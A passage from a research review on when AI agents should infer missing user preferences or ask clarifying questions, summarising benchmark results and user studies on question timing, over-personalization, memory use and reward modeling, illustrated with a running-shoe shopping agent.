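The agent can keep working while it waits, but some of that work may depend on the answer. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps it would normally need. The agents couldn't ask for it. For comparison, the researchers also ran each task with the information available from the start and without ever supplying it.

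The tasks came from three existing tests, covering online tool use, office work and code repair. The missing information could be the *goal* (what the user wanted the agent to produce), an *input* (such as which data to use), a *constraint* or *context*. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% | Available from the start |
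|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, online tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, code repair | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

In the tasks with online tools, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through barely helped. The benefit of learning a missing input fell more gradually. In code repair, even an answer 90% of the way through was better than none, so the figures don't support Gulati and colleagues' conclusion, as a general claim, that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. Timing had little effect in the office tasks, perhaps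 because the agents usually failed them even with full information.

The researchers explain the loss with a simple limit:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If half of them did, the answer is worth at most half of what it was worth at the start. This assumes the agent can't undo those actions. A shopping agent can discard a search for the wrong size, so an answer that comes late but before the agent pays mostly means wasted effort, while one that comes after may mean a return.

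For the running shoes, the agent should ask right away who will wear them, because the answer affects almost every search. It can wait until checkout to ask which address to use. But if the user is about to leave, it may be better to ask both questions together to avoid a second interruption.

In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions during 300 office sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are well behind today's, but an agent that asks this late may have already done work that the answer makes useless, and the user may have moved on to something else.

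### How questions affect the way people check the result

An early question can have a less obvious drawback than the few seconds it takes to answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people checked an AI assistant's recommendations less carefully after it had asked them questions.

In one study, 180 people recruited online were each given three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, renting an apartment, buying a car, and arranging a group dinner. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a stated requirement and an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose to install it themselves or pay for installation.

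The assistant immediately recommended one of the two options at random to half the participants. The other half first answered two questions, each about a different part of the decision, and received a recommendation based on their answers.

The researchers prepared all the recommendations in advance. Each person saw one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. For instance, a faulty recommendation might be a lock that the person could fit themselves, as they wanted, but with a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could accept each recommendation or say what they wanted to change.

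| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that it understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time spent deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
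| Described the planted error | 38% | 30% |

People were more satisfied and felt better understood when the AI asked them questions. They requested changes based on personal preference in 11% of cases, compared with 19% without questions, probably because their answers had already settled some of those preferences. They rated the questions almost 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them was an effort.

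Participants who had answered questions also spent about 46 seconds less on reviewing and deciding. This may have made up for the time they spent answering, which Zheng and colleagues left out of their analysis. But some of the reduction came from checking less carefully, since these participants accepted more faulty recommendations. A smaller share of them described the error, but that difference was not statistically significant, so it is less certain that they noticed fewer errors.

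The effect was strongest for the parts of a decision that the assistant had asked about. When the error was in one of those parts, people accepted the whole recommendation 60% of the time and described the error 23% of the time. When it was elsewhere, the figures were 43% and 37%. For example, someone who had chosen to fit the lock themselves could see that the assistant had followed this choice but overlook the late bracket. The 43% acceptance rate for errors elsewhere was close to the 39% among people who had answered no questions.

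A shopping agent could cause the same mistake. If it asks a runner which colour they want and then shows the right colour, the runner may not notice that this version arrives after the race. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should do extra checks on the parts it has asked about. The agent could compare the delivery date of the chosen colour with the deadline before showing the order.

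The earlier costs allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose one order in ten contains an error that costs $15, and the user avoids that loss by rejecting the order. If questions raise the acceptance of faulty orders from 39% to 52%, they add about 20 cents to the average loss per order. That is ten times the two cents for lost working time, and it could make a question about a detail such as colour not worth asking. It is still much less than the $3.75 that a question about an uncertain size can save.

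### What the experiment leaves open

Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether answering questions or getting better-fitting recommendations made people less careful, because the two always came together in their experiment. If people become less careful because a recommendation suits them, an agent that guesses well from their purchase history could have the same effect without asking any questions.

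The experiment had no purchase history, so it can't show whether people would check an order inferred from their history more or less carefully than one based on their answers. It compared asking with choosing at random, which is a much weaker alternative than guessing from ten past orders. The benefits of asking might have been smaller in a comparison with such a guess.

Participants didn't buy anything, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money. But the instructions told participants to compare each recommendation with the requirements, which a busy shopper may not do. The planted errors all broke a stated requirement, so the results may not apply to an agent that wrongly guesses an unstated preference.

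The questions were also better than many that agents ask. The researchers chose each one from three candidates and gave it two clear options, listing the advantages and drawbacks of each. Participants answered only six questions, and never the same one twice, so we can learn little from their answers about how a runner would feel if an agent asked for their shoe size on every order.

### Learning how much a person wants to be asked

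When an agent repeats a question, the user has to repeat the effort of answering and gains little or nothing. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments that suggest how this might affect people. In one, approving each of an agent's actions made the work feel like more effort without increasing trust. In another, people trusted an agent more when it asked them to approve only sensitive messages instead of every message. Search engine users were most satisfied when they answered a useful question, but they rated a search with a poor question below one with no question.

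People also differ in how much interruptions bother them. Li and colleagues cite a 17-day trial of a workplace chat agent in which people who generally disliked work messages felt more interrupted by it. In the e-mail experiment by Mark and colleagues, people who were more open to new experiences or had a greater need for structure finished interrupted work faster. Together, these traits explained only about 14% of the variation between people, so a personality test would be a poor way to estimate how much a question will bother someone. How that person has reacted to earlier questions may be a better guide.

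In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents adapt, within a single task, to the way a user wants to be helped. Adapting raised the average score for user experience by 7.6%, with gains of 3.6% to 11.6% across four models. Language models played the users and gave the scores, so the gain for real people is uncertain.

The team's later test, MemPABench, examines whether an agent can learn these preferences over time. It has four simulated users, based on anonymized characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the US version of *The Office*. Each user has 99 sessions with an agent over four months, and holds 14 preferences about how the agent should help. Two of these bear directly on the choice between inferring and asking:

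- **Missing information:** the agent should fill it in without asking, ask for everything at once, or ask for one thing at a time.
- **Autonomy:** the agent should ask before every change, ask only before important changes and anything that affects other people, or act and report afterwards.

Each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life, and the two may differ. Users never state their settings but reveal them through reactions, such as complaining about a reminder they didn't want. Five of the 99 sessions contain an event that changes a setting, such as an agent's action that turns out badly. At the end, the agent has to choose the right setting for each new situation it faces.

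Li and colleagues tested four models with four types of memory. Three of the memory types use retrieval: a simple search of old messages and two memory programs, Mem0 and MemOS. The fourth keeps a file of notes and puts the whole file in the prompt.

| What the agent had | Chose the right setting | Right in both work and personal life, where they differ | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
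| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search of old messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File of notes | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The correct setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

An agent choosing at random would be right 45.2% of the time. The three search-based memories were hardly better than chance, and no better than having no memory. The file of notes added almost ten percentage points.

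The search-based memories failed mainly because they retrieved the wrong material. They gave the agent a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 sampled cases, while the file did so in 60 of 111 cases. In one example, all four memories contained a user's objection to a reminder, but the agent saw it before a similar decision only when using the file. A shopping agent could easily make the same mistake. A search of its memory for "running shoes" will find the user's past orders but may miss that they wrote "Stop asking me about every little thing" while booking a flight.

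The file often led the agent to apply personal preferences at work, or work preferences in personal life, which is a form of over-personalization. When a user's preferences differed between the two settings, agents with the file got both right less often than agents with no memory.

Preferences about how to ask for information and how to handle several topics were the hardest to learn. Agents chose the right setting for these 34% to 44% of the time, depending on the memory, compared with an average of about 42% for random choice. Even agents that knew the correct setting didn't always follow it. When a user wanted questions, whether one at a time or all together, the agents often asked too few and made assumptions instead.

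These results come from only four simulated users, and the researchers set some of the users' preferences by hand because the television scripts gave too little evidence. The test also didn't focus on shopping. Still, agents chose correctly 99% of the time when they had the correct setting, so finding the preference was much harder than applying it.

An agent could ask the user once how much they want to be consulted. A runner might reply, "Check the size with me, but choose everything else yourself." The agent should record that this instruction applies to shopping and include it in every shopping prompt, rather than rely on a search to find it. It can then use the user's reactions to notice when the instruction needs to change.

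An agent can also use a different question cost for each person. Suppose one runner answers quickly and never complains, so a question costs them 20 cents, while another finds questions so irritating that each costs $4. If guessing the size loses $3.75 on average, the agent should ask the first runner and guess for the second. Just before a race, when a wrong size costs $60, guessing loses $15 on average, so the agent should ask both.

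## Whether current agents can tell what to infer and what to ask

A rule for when to ask helps only if the agent notices that the user has left a detail unspecified. For example, an agent that never considers the delivery date can't weigh the risk of a late parcel against the inconvenience of asking the user.

Ning and colleagues, at Apple and Ohio State University, built iPrefBench to test whether agents can tell when to infer a preference and when to ask. It runs on a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps for shopping, travel, banking, messages and other tasks. The apps hold data about one fictional person, Jordan Avery, whose history contains 3,051 events. The agent receives the whole history as text, along with one of 130 requests. It can tap, type, swipe or send Jordan a question. A language model plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks.

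One request is to pay back a friend who bought Jordan's ticket to a show. The agent can't tell from the history which friend it was or how much to send, so it can learn both only by asking. In one run, the agent asked about each and learned that it should send Theo Nguyen $85.

Coding agents drafted the tasks, and human reviewers checked every missing detail. If the evidence for an inferable detail was weak, the reviewers edited the history until it showed a clear preference, which makes inference easier in this test than with a real, untidy history. For ask-only details, the reviewers chose values that differed from the app's pre-filled default where they could, so an agent that accepted the default would usually be wrong. Accepting a default without asking is therefore riskier here than in a real shop, where standard delivery is often fine. About 58% of the tasks contain at least one ask-only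 detail.

### How iPrefBench scores questions

Each task has two kinds of criteria. Action criteria cover what the agent must do, such as booking a table. Personalization criteria cover the choices that depend on the user, such as the restaurant, the time and the number of guests. The agent succeeds at a task only if it meets every criterion.

Two further scores cover the agent's questions:

- recall = ask-only details the agent asked about / all ask-only details
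- precision = ask-only details the agent asked about / all its requests for information

Both scores pool all the tasks. A message that asks for three things counts as three requests, and a repeated question counts as another request. Suppose a shoe order has three ask-only details: the wearer, the delivery date and this month's budget. The agent asks who will wear the shoes, asks for the date twice, and asks for the brand, which the history already shows. Its recall is 2/3 and its precision is 2/4. An agent that asks about everything has perfect recall but poor precision.

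| Agent | Tasks fully right | Actions completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
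| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the actions but got only 47.7% of the tasks fully right, mainly because it chose the wrong values for details. No agent asked about more than roughly 44% of the details it could learn only by asking, although the prompt told the agents to ask when they couldn't settle something important. Between 23% and 40% of the questions they did ask were unnecessary.

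Kimi K3 asked the user about 16% of the ask-only details but got 39% of them right. The two figures are averaged differently, but the difference suggests that the agent often made lucky guesses. An agent's accuracy on these details can therefore overstate how well it recognizes missing information.

When Ning and colleagues scored the agents' messages, almost all were specific, answerable questions. How often agents ask also depends on the setting. In CoShop, which is set up as a conversation with a shopper, models typically asked six to ten questions, while agents on the simulated phone sent at most 0.35 messages per task.

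None of these seven models is the strongest available now, and none is from OpenAI. Newer agents may recognize more gaps, so the percentages are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes agents make than to how often today's best agents make them.

### Four ways to get a detail wrong

Ning and colleagues read all 175 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. At least 84% of each agent's failures included a mistake about the user's preferences. The researchers sorted these mistakes by where the answer could be found and whether the agent had considered the detail.

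| | The agent never considered the detail | The agent considered it and chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-only | **Silent default:** asked to book a trip in the coming days, it kept the dates the app had filled in | **Silent guess:** asked to book a ride "with friends", it assumed four people at most, but there were five |
| Inferable | **Missed inference:** it booked a Japanese restaurant without choosing a seat, though Jordan usually sits at the bar in such places | **Wrong inference:** asked to record the usual morning workout, it started a run, though Jordan had recently switched to cycling |

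Better calibration could prevent a silent guess, because the agent would see that it has little reason to assume four passengers. But it can't prevent a silent default, because the agent never estimates a probability for the dates. To catch silent defaults, a shopping agent could go through the order form before paying and list every field that neither the user nor the history has settled.

Noticing the gap isn't enough either. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking the user, then argued from past behaviour that it could guess.

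In 34 of the tasks, Jordan's habits were a poor guide. Some requests contradicted an old habit, some histories showed a recent change, and in 13 tasks the preferred option was unavailable. Agents got more details wrong than usual in the first two groups, but when the preferred option was unavailable they asked 2.3 times as many questions. They seem to respond better when the screen shows a problem than when they have to work out that a preference is uncertain.

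Some agents didn't ask even then. One had to buy the same ribeye steak as in an earlier order, but the shop no longer had it. The agent tried ten different searches instead of asking Jordan, who would have accepted a New York strip steak from another shop.

### More history, or a compulsory round of questions

More history helps agents infer preferences but does little to help them recognize what they need to ask. Ning and colleagues gave agents no history, a selection of relevant events, or the full record. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events, and the full record brought no further improvement. Its recall on details it could learn only by asking fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as the history grew. Agents with more history asked fewer questions overall, including fewer necessary ones.

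The agent did much better when it had to read the request and the history, list the details it couldn't settle, and ask the user about them before using the phone.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5, usual method | With question round | Qwen3.8-27B, usual method | With question round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully right | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Inferable details right | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
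| Ask-only details right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Questions per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

Claude Sonnet 5 could evidently identify most of the gaps when finding them was its only job, but more than half of its questions were now unnecessary. It asked 1.13 more questions per task and got another 14.6% of tasks fully right, or about eight extra questions per extra success. If a question costs the user $1, the round is worthwhile when a failed task costs more than about $8, which would be true of an order for running shoes but not of one for socks.

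The calculation leaves out tasks where the result improved but still wasn't fully correct, so it may understate the benefit. It also assumes that an unnecessary question burdens the user no more than a useful one, which is doubtful if the user has already answered that question.

### Applying preferences where they don't belong

Agents can also rely too much on a user's history. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied over-personalization in formal letters by giving language models the stored memories of ten invented users. Each memory held about 150 facts and five preferences about writing, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote messages for 39 combinations of recipient and task, such as a loan application to a bank officer.

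Three human annotators judged which of the five preferences were appropriate for each message, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. For example, bold type might suit a letter to the tax office, but jokes would not. The *misapplication rate* is the share of inappropriate preferences that a model applied, and the *appropriate application rate* is the share of appropriate ones that it applied. The researchers then added a prompt telling four of the models to apply preferences only where they suited the task.

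| Model | Misapplied | Misapplied with the extra prompt | Appropriately applied | Appropriately applied with the extra prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

In one study, a model wrote a loan application that greeted the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". All ten models tested could list the user's preferences perfectly when asked, so poor memory didn't cause the mistake.

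Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which apply more of the suitable preferences also misapply more of the unsuitable ones. That fits Mistral 7B, an old, small model that applied few preferences of either kind, but not these four models, which applied nearly the same share of suitable preferences while their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. An agent can therefore become more selective without neglecting the user's suitable preferences, and a few lines of instruction produce much of that improvement.

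Reasoning before writing gave mixed results. Without the extra prompt, it made two models apply more preferences of both kinds. With the prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did better on both measures than the non-reasoning version.

### Are stronger models worse at ignoring preferences?

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) uses a test called RPEval, which pairs an everyday request with a stored preference. The model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the whole answer. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for audio to help them sleep.

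When the preference should have been ignored, people ignored it 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28% and GPT-5 12%. The researchers call this inverse scaling, meaning that performance falls as models become more capable. They suggest that stronger models attend more to everything in the prompt. But the smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst at 6%, so only three models show the pattern. In BenchPreS, the later GPT-5.2 had the lowest misapplication rate of the four large models above. The evidence for a general decline is weak, but the results do show that greater ability alone doesn't solve the problem.

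The proposed remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats a request as evidence about what the user means:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The first factor on the right is how likely the user would be to word the request this way if they had a given intention, and the second is how plausible that intention is for this user. Someone who wanted drums at bedtime would probably have mentioned them, so a plain request for sleep audio counts against using the preference for drums. A language model can't calculate these probabilities directly, so RP-Reasoner has it write the request that each possible intention would have produced, rank the intentions by how closely those requests match the real one, and rank them again by plausibility. RP-Reasoner then chooses the intention with the best combined rank.

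In requests with several stored preferences, the method raised the share of preferences that models handled correctly from about 40% to 52%. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, it raised the share from 55% to 83%. An agent buying shoes could apply the same reasoning when a runner asks it to "get some trainers for Sam". The mention of Sam suggests that the runner doesn't want their own usual pair.

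### When writing the answer changes the decision

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (September 2026) locate the fault more precisely by comparing what models decide with what they write, using BenchPreS and an English translation of RPEval. They first asked models only to label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress". In a separate run, they asked for the finished answer, and another model scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the answer reflected preferences it should have left out. They call this score leakage.

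In BenchPreS, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should suppress, but its letters had a leakage score of 9.44. When a model had to label the preferences and then write the answer, its labels became less accurate.

| Model, on BenchPreS | Correctly suppressed when only labelling | Correctly suppressed when it also had to answer | Leakage when answering directly | Leakage with a separate decision |
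|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 19% | 9.33 | 2.71 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 66% | 9.04 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 77% | 9.51 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 90% | 9.44 | 1.06 |

To find out why, the researchers measured how strongly each model leaned towards one label:

s = log P(Apply) − log P(Suppress)

A positive score favours applying the preference. The study compared three prompts that all began with the labelling task. The first contained only that task, the second also told the model to print "Task completed", and the third also told it to answer the user. The second prompt barely raised the score, and sometimes lowered it. The third raised it for every model and set of cases. For Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS, the score rose by 3.03 on average, which multiplied the odds of "Apply" by about 20. The models still ranked suitable preferences above unsuitable ones almost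 as well, so they had kept the relevant knowledge but were too ready to apply every preference.

One remedy is to subtract the shift from the model's score. Suppose a runner asks for a gift for a colleague, and the score for using the runner's own favourite colour is −1 when the model only has to decide whether to use it. If the instruction to answer raises the score to +2, subtracting 3 restores the right decision, which is to ignore that colour. The researchers estimated the shift from a fifth of the cases and tested the correction on the rest. The share of BenchPreS preferences that Ministral-3-8B correctly suppressed rose from 15% to 71%. This method requires access to the model's internal scores, which a shop that rents a model from another company may not have.

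The other, simpler remedy has the model decide in one call and write the answer in a second call that receives the decisions. Leakage on BenchPreS fell to 1.06–3.32. Leakage fell less when users had only implied their preferences in conversation, from 6.2–7.3 to 4.9–6.2.

Jang and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, the largest of which had 31 billion parameters. These models did far better at the labelling task than those in the RPEval study, possibly because they were newer and chose between two labels instead of three.

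The compulsory question round on the simulated phone also separates a decision from the work that follows. Claude Sonnet 5 identified many more gaps when it didn't have to operate the apps at the same time. The two separations may help for different reasons, but a shopping agent could use both by deciding which stored preferences apply to an order and which details are still open before it starts searching.

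### Remembering a preference and failing to use it

Besides over-personalizing, an agent can recall a relevant preference and fail to act on it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) describes a user who mentions a peanut allergy in an email they want polished. When the user later asks for a Thai dish, the assistant suggests one with crushed peanuts.

The researchers gave 16 systems two separate tests of the same preference. The first asked about it directly, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The second set a task in which it should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. They used 1,000 preferences from 50 invented people and scored the systems on their *utilization rate*:

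preferences recalled and acted on / all preferences recalled

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full conversation history in its prompt, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it recalled. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% with the full history and 54.6% with Mem0, a program that extracts short facts from conversations. Systems did worst at using health preferences, where a mistake could hurt someone. The gap between recalling preferences and acting on them may be slightly overstated, because an answer passed only if it reflected the preference better than an answer written without any memory. A picnic plan that suited an allergy sufferer could fail if the plan written without memory suited them just as well.

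Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall also depended on how users revealed a preference. It recalled 99% of the preferences that users stated outright, 80% of those it could work out from a conversation on the subject, and only 49% of those that users mentioned in passing while doing something else. People often reveal things in passing, so a runner who asks for help with an e-mail about a sore knee may wrongly expect the agent to remember the injury when it later helps choose running shoes.

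To find out why, the researchers examined 722 cases in which the Mem0 system recalled a preference but didn't act on it. They first added the conversation containing the preference to the prompt. If the answer improved, the original search had missed that conversation. If not, they added the preference itself in a plain sentence. If that helped, the model had failed to recognize the preference in the conversation. If it didn't, the model had failed to apply the preference even when told it directly.

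| How the user revealed the preference | Cases | Search failed to find it | Model failed to recognize it | Model failed to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Implied by the conversation | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| Total | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

Supplying the right information fixed 84% of these failures, even with GPT-4o-mini, which is now a very old model. A shopping agent could therefore gain a lot by storing "has a sore left knee, needs cushioning" as a plain statement and checking for health and fit notes before every shoe order. The agent would then hold more information about the user's health, which creates legal and privacy problems.

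The kinds of preference tested probably explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the letters full of jokes and emojis. BenchPreS used short style instructions, which a model can follow without reasoning about their purpose. A pollen allergy, by contrast, affects a picnic plan only if the model infers that flowers are a problem. An agent might likewise use a runner's favourite colour on a gift for someone else, yet overlook the need for a wide fit when choosing the runner's own shoes.

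### Training agents to ask

Prompts can make agents ask more questions, but the question round on the simulated phone also produced many useless ones. Training can teach an agent which questions are worth asking. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with simulated users. They had a language model rewrite precise instructions for software engineering and web research tasks to leave out important details. The simulated user kept the precise version and could answer questions about it.

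Each user also had one of 20 preferences about the interaction, such as receiving no questions or receiving them only at the beginning. The researchers used 12 for training and kept eight for testing. The agent's reward had three parts:

R = R(task) + R(questions) + R(preference)

The first part of the score measured the result. The second added 0.05 if every question was easy, meaning the precise instructions contained the answer. It subtracted 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would have made the user do extra work, such as inspecting code. The third added 0.05 if the agent followed the user's preference about the interaction and subtracted a penalty if it didn't. An agent that solved the task and followed the preference would score 0.95 if it asked one question the user couldn't answer, and 0.55 if it instead asked one that required extra work.

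The researchers trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, and tested it on vague instructions. The coding task was to find which functions in a program needed changing.

| Agent, on the coding task | Task score | Sessions with low user effort | Followed the user's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Trained on the task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
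| Trained without the question reward | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training only on the result raised the task score just as much, but made the agent worse at following preferences about the interaction. With all three rewards, the agent asked at least one question in every vague coding task, up from half before training. It still seldom asked when the instructions were precise. During training, it first asked more questions of every quality, then fewer unanswerable ones. The compulsory question round did not produce this selectivity.

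Results with real people were less impressive. Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience work with three agents on 100 coding problems. Participants rated the trained agent 3.75 out of 5 overall on average, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants thought it asked about the right number in 79%, though some complained of generic or excessive questions. It solved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the untrained model and 85% for GPT-5, so it probably rated higher than the untrained model because it communicated better.

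None of these tasks had a purchase history, so the agent never had to choose between looking up an answer and asking for it. The reward also treats a question as easy if the user can answer it immediately. In a shopping task, that would encourage the agent to ask for a shoe size already in the order log. Designers of a shopping version could penalize questions about inferable details, using labels like those in iPrefBench.

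### Learning from people's judgments of memory use

To train an agent to use memory well, designers also need a reward that reflects what people want. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer answers that draw on their own memories. The 87 participants supplied recent ChatGPT questions, a profile and notes on the past month's events. For each question, a model wrote one answer with access to relevant memories and one without, and the participant chose between them. The researchers varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use memories.

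| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memory gave no clear advantage, and pushing the model to use it made participants like the answers less. The researchers chose questions where memory changed the answer a lot, so the figures don't cover everyday questions where it makes little difference. Under the middle instruction, participants preferred answers that used memory more often than not with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.2, but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

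Automatic judges chose answers with memory much more often than the participants did. On 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, the participants chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 and 81% for an existing reward model (a program that scores answers for use in training) when given the memories. An agent trained on such judges' scores could learn to over-personalize.

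The researchers therefore built a reward model from the participants' choices. A language model compared the two answers on about a dozen features, such as length, the relevance of the memories and unwarranted assumptions about the user. A simple statistical model then learned a weight for each:

P(person prefers the answer with memory) = σ(b + w · x)

Here x lists the differences between the answers, w contains the weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by people it hadn't seen in training, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2. Always choosing the answer without memory would have been right 55% of the time. When ten participants repeated some judgments three days later, they chose the same side in 74% of the cases where they had originally expressed a strong preference.

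The model's two largest weights showed that people favoured answers with more headings and greater length, neither of which concerns memory. The next largest were for relevant memories and justified assumptions. With only the three memory features, the model was 62.5% accurate. An agent trained on the full reward might therefore learn to write longer answers as well as to use memory better.

The researchers haven't yet used their model to train an assistant, and their participants judged single answers, not purchases. A runner can tell at once whether a reply overemphasizes an old injury, but may need several runs to learn whether the agent was right to buy shoes based on that injury.

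## How the policies can be tested against each other

The share of orders an agent gets right is a poor guide to whether it infers and asks at the right times, because an agent can succeed by luck. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents errands they could complete properly only by consulting the user, in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. When the simulated user refused to answer any questions, an agent running on GPT-5.5 still completed 12.8% of the errands. Results can also change from one attempt to the next. In VitaBench 2.0, the errands on which Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once in four attempts on 66% of errands, but all four times on only 34%.

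On some measures, an agent that guesses carelessly can score higher than one that asks. *Persona2Web* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) gave web agents vague requests and withheld the user's history. One agent program, AgentOccam, filled in the missing details with random values, while another, Browser-Use, asked the user for them and stopped. With the same model, o3, AgentOccam scored 0.50 out of 1 for carrying out the task and Browser-Use scored 0.28, because this score doesn't depend on whether the result suits the user. Neither program completed any task correctly once the researchers counted the user's preferences.

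An agent can also succeed by asking about everything, which a success rate doesn't penalize. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) gets around this with pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one version the user states a value the agent needs, and in the other the value is missing. The score is:

½ × (share of complete requests on which the agent acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back)

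A tester could pair one request for running shoes with two histories, one with ten orders in size 42 and one split evenly between 42 and 43. An agent that always acts without asking scores 0.5, as does one that always asks. Only an agent that can tell the two histories apart scores higher.

How often an agent asks is also not enough to show how good its policy is. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to ask, compared several methods on vague and complete instructions. Agents using some of these methods asked about the vague instructions equally often but differed substantially in how well they judged whether a question was necessary.

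### One score for every policy

The paired score treats a needless question and a reckless purchase as equally bad. To compare policies fairly, a tester has to weigh them:

total loss = sum of the error costs + question cost × number of questions

Suppose an agent handles 100 shoe orders in which only the size is unstated. In 60 of them, the history is clear, and guessing from it gives the right size 57 times. In the other 40, the history is unclear, perhaps because the latest pairs were in a new size, and guessing gives the right size only 18 times. As before, a wrong size costs the runner $15 and a question costs $1. When asked, runners give the wrong size 5% of the time.

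| Policy | Questions | Wrong sizes | Loss at $15 per error | Loss at $2 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
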